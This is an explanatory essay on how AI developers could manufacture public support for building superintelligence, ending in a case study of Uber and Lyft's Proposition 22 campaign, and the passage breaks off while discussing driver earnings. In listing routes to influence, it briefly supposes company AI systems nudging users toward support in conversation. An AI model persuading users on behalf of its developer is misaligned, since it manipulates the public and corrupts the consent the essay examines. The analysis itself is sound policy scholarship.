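# Manufactured public support for superintelligence: industry campaigns, AI persuasion and the conditions of real consent

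## What is the public buy-in condition, and how could it be met without real consent?

Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that would substantially outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about such an "ultraintelligent machine" as early as the 1960s. Nobody has built one yet, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, but several leading AI companies have said they aim to. Many scientists fear that people could not control such a system. Some of them want governments to ban its development until there is broad expert agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it.

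The public buy-in condition is the requirement that building superintelligence have public support. Polls can measure that support, but the companies that want to build superintelligence have the money and products to help shift public opinion. Polls could therefore show a majority in favour that falls well short of consent.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The public buy-in condition comes from the *Statement on Superintelligence* by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". Neither condition alone would be enough to lift the prohibition. The preamble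 defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

The Future of Life Institute released the statement on 22 October 2025, although its website also gives two other dates. The launch press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), is dated 27 March 2026 even though it describes the launch as happening "today", and the institute's list of open letters gives 22 September 2025. The institute's October newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, confirms the October date, and Bloomberg Government published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) the same day.

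The signatories are an unusual mix. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's top prize for work that underlies modern AI. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, evangelical leaders, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex also signed, as did some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The organisers brought in Bannon and Beck to try to appeal to Donald Trump's movement, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*.

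Almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of that October. The latest count on the statement's own page, from late July 2026, is 71,390, including 5,000 who signed through a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's list of open letters showed 134,015 a month earlier. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and the lower one is safer to use because the page explains where at least some of the signatures came from. Neither figure can measure public buy-in or the lack of it, because a signature count shows how many people signed but not what everyone else thinks.

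### What would count as buy-in

The statement contains no method for measuring buy-in and names nobody to measure it. It also leaves open who counts as the public (Americans or everyone superintelligence would affect), how large a majority is "strong", and how long that majority would have to last. The signatories also differ in how much they emphasize the condition. In Hardin's press release, Bengio asks for the public to have "a much stronger say" in decisions about its future, while the AI researcher Stuart Russell describes the statement as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

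Critics quickly objected to the statement's vagueness. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi, who signed the statement, collects the objections and replies. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", because enforcing it would take a global body with enormous power. The essayist Scott Alexander answered that people can first establish that they share a concern and work out the plan afterwards. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, argued that reformers were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour rules are far easier to implement.

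Tegmark's analogy holds up reasonably well for the prohibition but less well for the exit clause. Legislators could settle the meaning of "child" over time without putting the ban itself in doubt, whereas an undefined condition for lifting a ban lets whoever wants it lifted propose the definition. Ball said he would have kept quiet about a statement that read "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to the "until", though his worry was how research could proceed under it rather than who would define the condition. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed that the drafters had meant the "until" as a concession to people like Ball.

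There are at least four ways to read "strong public buy-in", and they would not give the same answer.

An opinion poll is the cheapest way to meet the condition. It also seems closest to the institute's own practice, since the institute published a US poll along with the statement, and its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK". That poll covered only Americans, however. Respondents may also have thought about the subject for only ten seconds, and the wording of the question can change the result.

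A referendum would give every eligible voter a say, and the result could bind the government. But it would follow a campaign and take place on a known date, so anyone with money to spend on swaying opinion would know exactly when it had to be favourable, and would need it to be favourable only for that one vote.

Legislators could decide on the public's behalf, roughly as they would under the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes a permanent ban, and the sponsors' summary has no buy-in clause. Lifting the ban would therefore take another act of Congress, and the public could influence that decision only through elections and lobbying. The bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*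 (2026).

Market behaviour could also be counted as buy-in, since people buy AI products and use them daily. One reader of Zvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met the statement's conditions. Most technologies probably arrived because people adopted them, without anyone asking the public first. But if adoption counts as buy-in, the condition is met almost automatically, even though using a chatbot to draft letters doesn't show that someone supports building superintelligence.

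The same country could plausibly reject superintelligence in a poll, split evenly in a referendum, elect a legislature that approves it, and use its precursors every day. So whoever picks the measure has much of the power to decide whether the public buy-in condition is met. Developers and opponents would each have reason to prefer the measure most favourable to their side.

Even a well-run poll on superintelligence needs an agreed definition of the word, and by late 2026 there no longer was one. Hardin's press release defines it more loosely than the statement it announces, with "most cognitive tasks" in place of "essentially all". Sanders and Casar's definition is much broader. Their ban would cover systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which some people would say existing products already do. It would also cover any system able to plan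 and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. In Britain, Alex Sobel MP introduced a bill that defines superintelligence by the threat it poses, as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or circumvent the authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he had directed his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, mainly because he thinks it sounds better. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* judged from his remarks that he did not know the word had a specific meaning. If the usage spreads, a survey question about "super intelligence" will pick up approval of spam filters and medical scans. Even without any deception by a developer, somebody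 will then be able to present the result as buy-in for something the respondents never had in mind.

Others have since repeated the statement's demand without filling the gap. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, from another broad coalition, includes both conditions, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The most detailed attempt to turn the prohibition into law is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes both of the statement's conditions. Under the treaty, states would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic done in training) and would monitor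 runs above 10²². But in the paper's abstract, the halt ends when AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk, which matches the statement's safety condition and leaves out public buy-in.

### Who needs the permission, and who can influence it

Under the buy-in condition, developers would need the public's approval. But they can pay for much of what the public sees and hears about AI, and they run the systems that a growing share of the public consults for information. This gives them a conflict of interest, whether or not anyone acts on it.

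There is a little evidence that people in the industry have thought this way. Kokotajlo recalled hearing remarks at OpenAI along the lines of "We need to sell the public on AGI", since otherwise people would be angry and not let the company build it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that roughly matches humans at all kinds of tasks.) This is weak evidence, because it is one critic's memory of unnamed colleagues. At most it suggests that somebody at the company thought public permission had to be won by selling people on the technology.

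The industry is also divided. The Los Angeles Times described Trump's resistance to oversight as putting him at odds with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a member of OpenAI's safety staff, publicly backed the Sanders and Casar ban. Still, an executive can sincerely want regulation and also want the public to eventually agree to superintelligence.

Plenty of businesses need approval from people they are able to influence. A mining company that wants a village's consent can advertise, donate to the school and hire half the council's relatives. It does not usually also supply the assistant that villagers ask about the risks of mining. For AI developers there are four main routes to a favourable answer:

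- They can pay for campaigns, through advertising, lobbying and election spending that favours superintelligence or the politicians who would permit it.
- They can fund the newsrooms, universities and think tanks from which people learn about AI, and so affect what those people come to believe.
- Their AI systems can persuade users directly, in conversation, either because someone set them up to do so or because their answers lean that way.
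- Their products can become so embedded in work and daily life that, by the time anyone asks the public, refusing costs more than most people are willing to pay.

In the United States, a political action committee (PAC) pools money to influence elections, and the law limits what an ordinary PAC may accept from each donor and give to each candidate. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums, including money from companies, as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It must disclose its donors to the election regulator, so a determined voter can usually find out who paid. Dark money is political spending through nonprofits that need not name their donors. If a donor gives to a nonprofit and the nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing lists only the nonprofit. None of this money has to be spent on messages about AI. If legislators are the ones whose permission is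 needed, it may be enough to help elect friendly ones with advertisements about taxes.

### Changed minds and faked ones

Some of these methods change what people think, while others invent public support or make it look wider than it is. Astroturfing means presenting a paid or organised campaign as spontaneous support from ordinary people. In the crudest version, a contractor sends a legislature thousands of letters under the names of people who never wrote them. AI makes this cheaper, since a language model can write each letter in a different voice. In a less clear-cut version, a company recruits real customers who hold the opinion and coaches them to speak as if they had come forward on their own.

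Simulated support and sincere support produced by a campaign need different remedies. Identity checks catch invented supporters. The Future of Life Institute screens its own petitions for them with email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and human review. A secret ballot restricted to registered voters would exclude most simulated support, but it would still count a real voter who sincerely favours superintelligence because of a two-year campaign by the company that will build it. Social scientists call such a preference endogenous because it is partly produced by the party that later uses it as a justification.

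An endogenous preference can still have value. Every opinion is shaped by something, and a developer might persuade people with arguments that are true and good. Manufactured support is a narrower category, covering approval obtained by methods that would make it invalid as consent and simulated approval that nobody holds. Separating invalid methods from acceptable ones requires tests, such as whether the claims were true and whether people could still refuse.

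Researchers who study persuasion usually report a persuasive effect, which is the difference in average agreement between two randomly assigned groups. One group sees a message or talks with an AI system, while the control group gets nothing or something irrelevant. Everyone then rates their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100. If the control group averages 42 and the other group averages 50, the persuasive effect is 8 points. Everyone may have moved by 8 points, or one person in five by 40, so an 8-point effect does not mean that 8% of people switched sides.

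How much a given effect changes a vote depends on where people started. In a hypothetical public of 100 people, 40 rate superintelligence at 70, 20 rate it at 47, and 40 rate it at 10. If a campaign raises everyone's rating by 5 points, the middle group crosses the midpoint, and support goes from 40% to 60%. If those 20 people had also started at 10, the same campaign would have changed no votes. The measure also doesn't distinguish between methods of persuasion. A false claim and a sound argument can each produce an effect of 8 points, and a poll taken the next day would count the resulting support in the same way.

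## When does shaping opinion make consent invalid?

Outside opinion polls, people usually treat approval won by lying very differently from approval won by good argument. If a surgeon lies about the risks of an operation, the patient's signature gives the surgeon no right to operate. The case against counting manufactured support as buy-in extends that idea from one patient to a whole public:

1. Consent justifies an act only if the party seeking it did not obtain it by wrongful influence.
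2. The companies that want to build superintelligence can exert wrongful influence on the public.
3. So a poll or vote that shows strong support for superintelligence may justify nothing.

The first premise is hard to dispute in the surgeon's case, but it is less simple for a public, which never consents as one person. When 55% of voters approve of superintelligence, the other 45% have to live with it although they refused, whereas a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses. Wrongful influence may also not change the result. If support stands at 55% and a company's lies won over 3 voters in every 100, there would still be a majority without those voters, but there would not be one if the lies had won over 10.

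The premise is also too narrow, because it covers only the party seeking consent. A foreign government or an enthusiast with a network of fake accounts could spread the same lies without the company's knowledge. Voters would be just as mistaken about what they had agreed to, even though the company was blameless.

The second premise is only that companies *can* exert such influence. Surgeons can lie to patients too, but people don't treat every signed consent form as invalid for that reason. The capacity to deceive is a reason to ask how support came about before treating it as permission, which is why the conclusion contains the word "may". If the consent is invalid, the company is in roughly the same position as if it had never asked. This doesn't show that the public would have refused, or that building superintelligence is wrong.

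Most of the difficulty is in the word "wrongful".

### The manufacture of consent

The phrase "manufacture of consent" comes from the American journalist Walter Lippmann. In *Public Opinion* (1922), he wrote that political leaders like to believe they have merely uncovered a programme already in the public's mind, and that they are usually deceiving themselves. In his account, people start with vague feelings, for example that prices are too high, and a leader can attach many different policies to these feelings. Prudent leaders then consult people enough to "make them feel that they have freely willed the result".

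He thought leaders had the most freedom when a policy's results were hidden or delayed and people had not yet felt its burdens. Superintelligence fits that description well, since nobody has experienced it and people can approve of it in a poll without giving anything up. He also pointed out that believing in a policy doesn't make it work. A nation may come to believe that higher freight rates will make the railways prosperous, but they won't if shippers and consumers can't afford the price. In the same way, public support can't make superintelligence safe, however people came to support it.

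The economist Joseph Schumpeter went further in *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy* (1942), arguing that a citizen's will deserves respect in politics only if the citizen forms it independently of pressure groups and propaganda. He thought this seldom happened on national questions. He argued that organised groups largely create what passes for the will of the people, and he called the result a "manufactured will", "the product and not the motive power of the political process".

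He thought political persuasion was worse than advertising. Advertisements with pretty faces can't sell a bad cigarette forever, because smokers eventually notice the taste. Voters often can't try out a momentous decision without risking serious harm, so they don't learn from experience in time. He accepted that it might be impossible to fool all the people in the long run, but found little comfort in this because a short-run mistake can change history permanently. A public that regretted superintelligence might have no way to go back.

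Schumpeter didn't measure any of this. He drew on Gustave Le Bon's psychology of crowds while granting that its factual basis was narrow. He also believed that voters respond promptly and rationally when their own money is at stake, which suggests that campaigns could more easily change minds about a distant loss of control than about jobs or electricity bills. The groups he had in mind include idealists as well as businesses, so his argument discredits a majority against superintelligence as much as a majority for it. He used the argument to reject the classical theory of democracy, so anyone who wants to keep the public buy-in condition can't accept all of it.

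Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky took Lippmann's phrase for the title of *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), in which they blamed the ownership and funding of news media more than outright lying. In *Deterring Democracy*, Chomsky (1991) quoted Lippmann as saying that "the manufacture of consent" had become "a self-conscious art". Lippmann actually called persuasion the self-conscious art, and mentioned the manufacture of consent two paragraphs earlier. Chomsky's mistake in joining the two passages is easy to forgive, because Lippmann himself moves freely between persuasion and the manufacture of consent. But the case against manufactured support depends on distinguishing them, because no campaign could ever earn consent if all persuasion manufactured it.

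Edward Bernays, a founder of the public relations profession, saw no need to separate them. In *The Engineering of Consent* (1947), he argued that free speech includes a right of persuasion and that engineering consent is "the very essence of the democratic process, the freedom to persuade and suggest". This is probably the best defence available to an AI company. It has a right to argue its case, and the public has good reason to want to hear it, since developers know more about their systems than almost anyone else. Silencing developers would leave voters worse informed.

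Bernays said that campaigners should equip themselves with facts, help people understand the issue, and turn away clients they consider antisocial. But he left campaigners to judge whether they had met these conditions, and the same essay says that a leader facing urgent decisions often can't wait for the public to understand. It also advises campaigners to study people's subconscious motives and to create news by staging events. He had been franker in his book *Propaganda* (1928). SourceWatch's *Edward Bernays* quotes a passage that suggests one could control the masses "according to our will without their knowing about it". In *Manipulating Public Opinion* (1928), Bernays claimed that the manipulator protects the public from his own aggressiveness by teaching it to ask for what it wants. This is a weak safeguard because it depends on the manipulator.

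A company's right to argue allows it to campaign, but that right does not make the resulting public support valid consent. A car dealer has the right to advertise, and a buyer whom the dealer deceived can still get out of the contract.

### Preferences that a company helps create

A company can also change what people want without arguing for anything. *Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles, 1998) reviewed evidence that markets and other economic institutions change people's values and tastes, which economists had long assumed were fixed. This makes it hard to judge a policy by whether people prefer it. Suppose 30% of the public favours superintelligence today, and that approval would rise to 60% if somebody built it, as people got used to it, but fall to 20% if nobody did. The public would then endorse whichever decision it ended up living with, so people today could not use either later figure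 to decide what to choose.

The length of a relationship matters too. A shopper and a fruit seller barely affect each other, but in a lasting relationship, such as a job for life, one party may be able to arrange things so that the other's preferences change. Years of daily reliance on an AI assistant look more like the job. Bowles cites an experiment in which Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people different sets of tasks and, in less than four hours, shifted their attitudes on subjects the tasks had never mentioned. He thought such influences, where studied, were at least as powerful as deliberate indoctrination or advertising. If that is right, rules for political advertising would miss much of a developer's influence. But he also admitted that few of the effects he listed had evidence strong enough to convince a confirmed sceptic, and he was writing long before AI assistants existed.

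The same thing happens with older technologies. Sunstein (2017), in *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law*, attributes the public's dislike of policies that discourage driving partly to people's attachment to what they already have.

People form adaptive preferences when they adjust their wants to what seems possible. The standard example is the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), asks why satisfying people's wants should be the measure of a just decision if those wants come from a process that has already limited the choice. The fox thinks he has lost nothing, but only because he was sure he would never get the grapes. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes Elster's kind of adaptation as an unconscious way to escape the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

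With superintelligence, preferences could adapt in the opposite direction. Someone convinced that it will arrive whatever the public thinks may start to like the idea, because dreading the unavoidable is unpleasant. A pollster would record that person as a supporter. The preface to a later edition of *Sour Grapes* describes the extreme case, in which people's preferences adapt to anything. Every policy would then satisfy them, so their preferences would give no guidance about which to choose.

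Conventional conditions for a fair vote don't cover how voters came to hold their preferences. The conditions that Elster (1986) takes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, include that everyone counts equally, that nobody is a dictator, and that nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. A vote could satisfy all of these even if a campaign of lies had shaped what voters wanted.

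Still, adaptation may be the wrong thing to blame. *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) objects to philosophers' relentless focus on adaptive preferences, and the complaint has some merit because people often adapt sensibly. Elster's own chapter opens with the prayer for the serenity to accept what one cannot change. Adapting to superintelligence seems objectionable mainly when the company made it look inevitable although it wasn't, or when the company really did close off the alternatives. The fault is a false claim in the first case and the loss of a real choice in the second.

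### Every view comes from somewhere

The most serious objection to this argument is that every preference is shaped by something. Bowles quotes psychologists who conclude that adults acquired almost all their likes and dislikes. Schumpeter conceded in a footnote that even "genuine" wills result from past influences, including propaganda. The political theorist Lisa Disch makes a similar point about elections. She argues that representatives help form the views they go on to represent, so the public has no fully formed will beforehand for a legislature to copy.

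If outside influence were enough to invalidate a view, nobody could consent to anything. A public's rejection of superintelligence after years of frightening films would be as invalid as its acceptance after years of advertisements. Looking for an earlier preference that nobody had influenced would not help, because earlier preferences were influenced too.

This defeats the claim that support for superintelligence is void merely because developers helped to produce it, but the support could still be void because of how they produced it. If two jurors vote to acquit, one after hearing the evidence from both sides and the other after reading a forged letter that somebody slipped under the door, both votes have causes. But only the first juror had reasons that the court could examine and the prosecutor could answer.

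Schumpeter instead treated a will as genuine if people held it at a given moment independently of attempts to manufacture it, though he admitted that the distinction was difficult and would not work in every case. Under this test, a company could deceive the public for two years, stop a year before the vote, and then claim that the resulting preferences were genuine because no current campaign was sustaining them. Judging consent therefore has to include how people formed their views, not only the pressures on them at the time of the vote.

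Discounting people's views because of how they formed them risks paternalism. Cass Sunstein argued in *Preferences and Politics* (1991) that a democracy need not take private preferences as given. *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?* describes the cases he used to argue that public action on preferences can be reasonable, including addiction and wants that people form in miserable conditions. He gave public deliberation a central role in deciding what to do about them. But *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* raises the worry that the stricter a theory's conditions on which desires count, the easier it becomes to override what people actually want. An opponent of superintelligence could define real consent so strictly that no public would ever give it, making a permanent ban look conditional.

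Any test of consent should therefore judge how a campaign wins support, regardless of the conclusion it promotes, and should apply to opponents' campaigns as well as developers'. When support fails the test, the public should be asked again under fairer conditions, without assuming that it was actually opposed. Asking again still helps opponents somewhat, because the prohibition stays in place in the meantime. That advantage seems acceptable when the decision may be irreversible, though someone who expects superintelligence to cure their illness could reasonably disagree.

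### Five tests of consent

Research on online manipulation and medical consent offers a way to separate acceptable methods of shaping opinion from those that make consent invalid. *Online Manipulation* (Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Persuasion offers reasons that the person can see and reject. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) holds that patients authorise a treatment when they act intentionally, with understanding, and free of other people's control. In their view, reasoned persuasion never controls a patient, coercion always does, and manipulation can fall anywhere in between.

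Neither work was about a public vote on superintelligence, and no single author proposes the five tests below. They summarise what the literature would seem to require:

- **The claims were true.** People who rely on a false claim don't understand what they are authorising.
- **The source was disclosed.** Voters can't allow for a speaker's interests if they don't know who is speaking.
- **The other side was heard.** A campaign can mislead people with nothing but accurate statements. Schumpeter called selective information "an attempt to lie by speaking the truth".
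- **The view survives further information.** Nobody can observe understanding directly, but support that collapses when people learn more probably didn't rest on much of it.
- **Refusal remained possible.** Agreement means little if the people asked could not realistically have said no.

The tests overlap, and they are matters of degree. No campaign gets every fact right, and one wrong statistic shouldn't cancel a national vote. A fault should invalidate consent only if it was big enough to have changed the answer. The tests could also miss a chatbot that reaches someone when they are lonely or frightened, if its claims are true, openly sponsored and balanced by the other side's case. Only the fourth test has much chance of exposing that, if the person feels differently a week later.

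### Three campaigns that reach 55%

Imagine three campaigns that each change the minds of 25 people out of 100, raising support for superintelligence from 30% to 55%.

In the open campaign, a developer advertises under its own name. It presents accurate evidence that superintelligence could speed up medical research, acknowledges the risk of losing control, and debates opponents who get equal airtime. The hidden campaign uses the same evidence and faces the same opponents, but the message comes from a patients' association that the developer secretly funds. In the pressure campaign, the developer first makes its existing AI systems essential to hospitals and payrolls. It then truthfully announces that it will withdraw them if voters reject superintelligence.

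| Test | Open campaign | Hidden campaign | Pressure campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims were true | Yes | Yes | Yes, the threat is real |
| Source was disclosed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Other side was heard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| View survives further information | Unknown until someone checks | Unknown until voters learn who paid | Probably, since the threat remains |
| Refusal remained possible | Yes | Yes | Only at a very high cost |

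The obvious remedy for the hidden campaign is to tell voters who paid for it and ask them again. If support drops from 55% to 45%, the developer had a majority only because it hid its role. If support stays at 55%, the developer still behaved badly, but its secrecy may not have decided the result.

Giving voters more information would not counter the pressure campaign, because they already understand their position and would rather have working hospitals. The campaign passes four of the five tests and is arguably the worst of the three. Not every loss that follows from refusal is pressure, though. Voters who turn down superintelligence may give up new medicines, and a developer that points this out is making an argument. Withdrawing existing services is different because the developer chose to make that a consequence of a "no" and could reverse the choice at any time. The case would be less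 clear if hospitals had gradually become dependent without anyone making a threat, since the same 25 people might change their minds for the same reason and nobody would be to blame.

The tests can also conflict. Suppose support won by the open campaign falls to 40% after people have two more weeks to read about the subject, while support won by the hidden campaign stays at 55% even after newspapers reveal who paid. The honest developer now has the weaker claim to public support. It wronged nobody, but 40% is not a majority, so that support can't count as strong buy-in.

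The hidden campaign's 55% is harder to judge. If it counts, the next company will know that it can hide its funding, disclose it shortly before the vote and keep the supporters. Support may also be weaker than the 55% suggests. Bowles describes how people bring their opinions into line with what they have already done, so a voter who spent months campaigning with the patients' association might stay loyal after the revelation for that reason alone. An immediate second vote would not undo this. It would be safer to publish the funding, give opponents time to respond and hold the vote some months later, with a separate penalty for the developer whatever the result.

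## What does Uber and Lyft's Proposition 22 show about companies winning a public vote?

In November 2020, Uber, Lyft and three delivery companies asked Californians to pass Proposition 22, which would exempt them from a state labour law, and 58.6% of voters agreed. The companies needed the public's permission to keep their business model, and they controlled some of the channels through which people heard about the measure. AI developers would be in a similar position under the public buy-in condition.

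### From AB5 to the state Supreme Court

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the labour law, Assembly Bill 5 (AB5), in September 2019. It treats workers as employees unless the company can show that they are free of its control, do work outside its usual business, and have their own independent business doing the same kind of work. A ride-hailing company would struggle to show that driving is outside its usual business. Employees get a minimum wage, paid sick leave, unemployment insurance and compensation for injuries at work, and independent contractors generally don't.

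Uber, Lyft and DoorDash had each put $30 million into campaign accounts before Newsom signed the bill, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 22, App-Based Drivers as Contractors and Labor Policies Initiative (2020)*. Lyft's spokesman said at the time that the companies still wanted a deal with the legislature, so the money was probably also a bargaining threat. They didn't get a deal, and that October they filed their own proposed law, which California would put to the voters if they collected enough signatures.

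In August 2020 a judge ruled that Uber and Lyft were violating AB5. An appeals court agreed 12 days before the election, so the companies would soon have to change how they treated drivers unless Proposition 22 passed. It passed by 9,958,425 votes to 7,027,820.

A union and several drivers then sued. A trial judge threw out the whole measure in 2021, an appeals court restored most of it in 2023, and the California Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in July 2024. *Castellanos v. State of California* (2024) settled only whether voters may make laws about compensation for injured workers when the constitution gives the legislature "unlimited" power over the subject. The justices did not consider whether the companies had misled anyone, so a legally valid vote can still fail the five tests of consent.

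### The campaign

The companies raised $205.4 million, then a record for a California initiative, or about $21 for every yes vote. Their opponents, mostly labour unions, raised $18.9 million, or less than $3 for every no vote. Mark DiCamillo, who ran the main pre-election polls at UC Berkeley, said in the Los Angeles Times' *How Uber and Lyft persuaded California to vote their way* (2020) that it was "impossible not to get exposed to their ads". He said the volume of ads also made it harder for other ballot campaigns to reach voters.

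Opponents could buy some television time, but they could not campaign through the companies' apps. The Markup's *Gig-Worker-Based Tech Companies Are Throwing Everything at a California Election* (2020) describes a prompt that Uber riders had to "confirm" before a ride. In it, Uber said that Proposition 22 would prevent large increases in prices and waiting times. One customer received a campaign banner in Dublin, almost two years after he was last in California. DoorDash gave restaurants "Yes on 22" takeaway bags. LAist reported that some Uber drivers could not pick up rides until they pressed either "Yes on Prop 22" or "OK".

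Drivers sued over this, alleging that Uber had also pressed them to record supportive videos and state their support in surveys. Uber called the suit meritless, and a judge refused a temporary order against the company because he saw no evidence that it had punished anyone. California law forbids employers from coercing their employees politically, but an employment lawyer told The Markup that she knew of nothing to stop a company from dropping a contractor who disagreed with it. Drivers classed as contractors therefore lacked this protection, and the measure would confirm that classification.

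Riders could see that the in-app messages came from Uber, so these did reasonably well on disclosure, but the mailers did much worse. In October, voters received a "Feel the Bern, Progressive Voter Guide" that recommended a yes vote. Its title borrowed a slogan of Senator Bernie Sanders, who opposed the measure and called the mailer a lie. The yes campaign had paid a political consulting firm $20,000 for its place in the guide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Don’t get ‘Berned’ by sleazy slate mailers* (2020). Vice traced this guide and two others, aimed at women and Latino voters, to the same firm, whose founder was treasurer of the supposed organisations behind all three.

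Mailers like these date back to at least the 1950s in California, according to CalMatters (2020). They are legal because the state's ban on false advertising covers products but not political campaigns, as the radio station KCBX reported when covering an earlier local vote. Still, $20,000 was about a ten-thousandth of the yes campaign's budget, and this mailer seems unlikely to have decided a vote with a margin of almost three million.

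The campaign also advertised an endorsement from the California chapter of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and paid $85,000 to a public affairs firm run by the chapter's president. A voter who took the endorsement as an independent judgement would probably have wanted to know about the payment, even though it doesn't prove that the endorsement was bought.

Uber and Lyft also made threats, saying they might have to end service in California. The yes campaign's *Independent Surveys Show Groundswell of Support Among Drivers for Prop 22* warned that if drivers became employees, a typical $15 ride would cost between $19 and $30, waiting times might double, and 80 to 90% of drivers would lose their work. Some of this could have been an honest forecast, since employees do cost more. But closing down would have been the companies' own decision, and voters had no good way to tell whether they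 were bluffing. Greg Ferenstein, a researcher at the nonprofit Tech4America, thought people may have voted yes because they feared the consequences of a no vote. The threat had force because so many people already used the apps, although Californians had managed without them a decade or so earlier.

Finally, the companies made their victory hard to undo. The legislature can amend Proposition 22 only if seven-eighths of each chamber agrees and the change furthers the measure's purpose, so six of the 40 senators can block any amendment. California's legislators normally can't amend a voter-approved law without another public vote, so the clause gave them slightly more power than they would otherwise have had, but many initiatives allow amendment by a two-thirds vote. The clause also doesn't cover the drivers' status as contractors, which only another public vote can change.

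The unions argued that nobody had told voters the measure would also make it harder for legislators to give drivers collective bargaining rights. The appeals court removed that part of the measure in 2023. The 2024 ruling left open whether Proposition 22 can stop the legislature from giving drivers injury compensation.

### What yes voters thought they were choosing

Voters could find accurate information if they looked for it. *Prop 22*, an official voter guide from the California Secretary of State, said in its heading that the measure "exempts" the companies from providing employee benefits to certain drivers, and it printed a short argument from each side. But Ballotpedia calculated that a reader would need about 18 years of schooling to follow the official ballot summary comfortably.

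Capitol Weekly's *An early-voting survey of the ballot propositions*, the best-known evidence of voter confusion, asked people who had already voted by mail how they would describe their vote.

| Purpose of the vote | Yes voters | No voters |
|---|---|---|
| Ensuring that businesses like Uber, Lyft and DoorDash can continue | 53% | 13% |
| Ensuring that their "employees" can earn livable wages | 40% | 78% |
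| Don't know | 7% | 9% |

Steward, Aguera Reneses and colleagues, researchers critical of the measure, took the 40% as a sign that these voters cared about working conditions but did not understand what they were voting for. That is plausible, but the survey cannot establish it, because respondents had to choose one of two motives and nobody tested what they knew. A well-informed voter could have picked the wage answer because the measure included a pay guarantee, or because drivers who lost their work would earn no wages. The wording may also have confused people, since it called the drivers employees when the dispute was about whether they were.

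The sample was large but not necessarily representative. The preliminary results that the Los Angeles Times reported covered 23,500 voters, all of whom had returned their ballots by mail, and the early returns leaned heavily Democratic. Capitol Weekly's first results showed the measure ahead by only 52% to 48%.

Even so, mistaken yes votes could have decided the result. Proposition 22 would have failed if 15% of its supporters had voted no instead. If 40% of all yes voters really were trying to secure a living wage, a little over a third of that group would have been enough to defeat it, provided they were mistaken and would have voted no once corrected, but nobody knows how many were mistaken.

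Better information might have helped less than this calculation suggests. Burnett and Garrett studied how people decide on ballot initiatives and found, to their surprise, that better-informed voters were no more likely than uninformed ones to make reasoned decisions.

The evidence from after the vote is mixed. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *California App Drivers Seem Happy that Proposition 22 Passed* cites a Washington Post report that some Californians regretted voting yes because they had thought they were giving drivers new benefits. But regretful voters are easy to find after any election. The companies' coalition, Protect App-Based Drivers and Services (2022), said that 59% of Democrats supported the measure, whereas Uber (2021) said that 47% of Democrats had voted for it. If both figures are right, support among Democrats grew. However, both figures come from the winning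 side, and people may have become used to the new arrangement, as the research on endogenous preferences would predict.

The coalition also surveyed drivers in 2023, and 83% said they supported the law. Steward and colleagues say that some of the driver surveys used in the original campaign required workers to respond before they could accept jobs, which makes those surveys a poor measure of what drivers thought of the companies.

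### What drivers earned

Whether the wage voters were mistaken depends partly on what drivers earn. Estimates before the vote ranged from $5.64 to $27.58 an hour, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Prop. 22* (2020). The lowest came from UC Berkeley's Labor Center. The Daily Bruin (2020), a student newspaper, reported that the Berkeley researchers had independent funding and accounted for long waits and car repairs. Lyft funded a UC Riverside study that gave these factors less weight.

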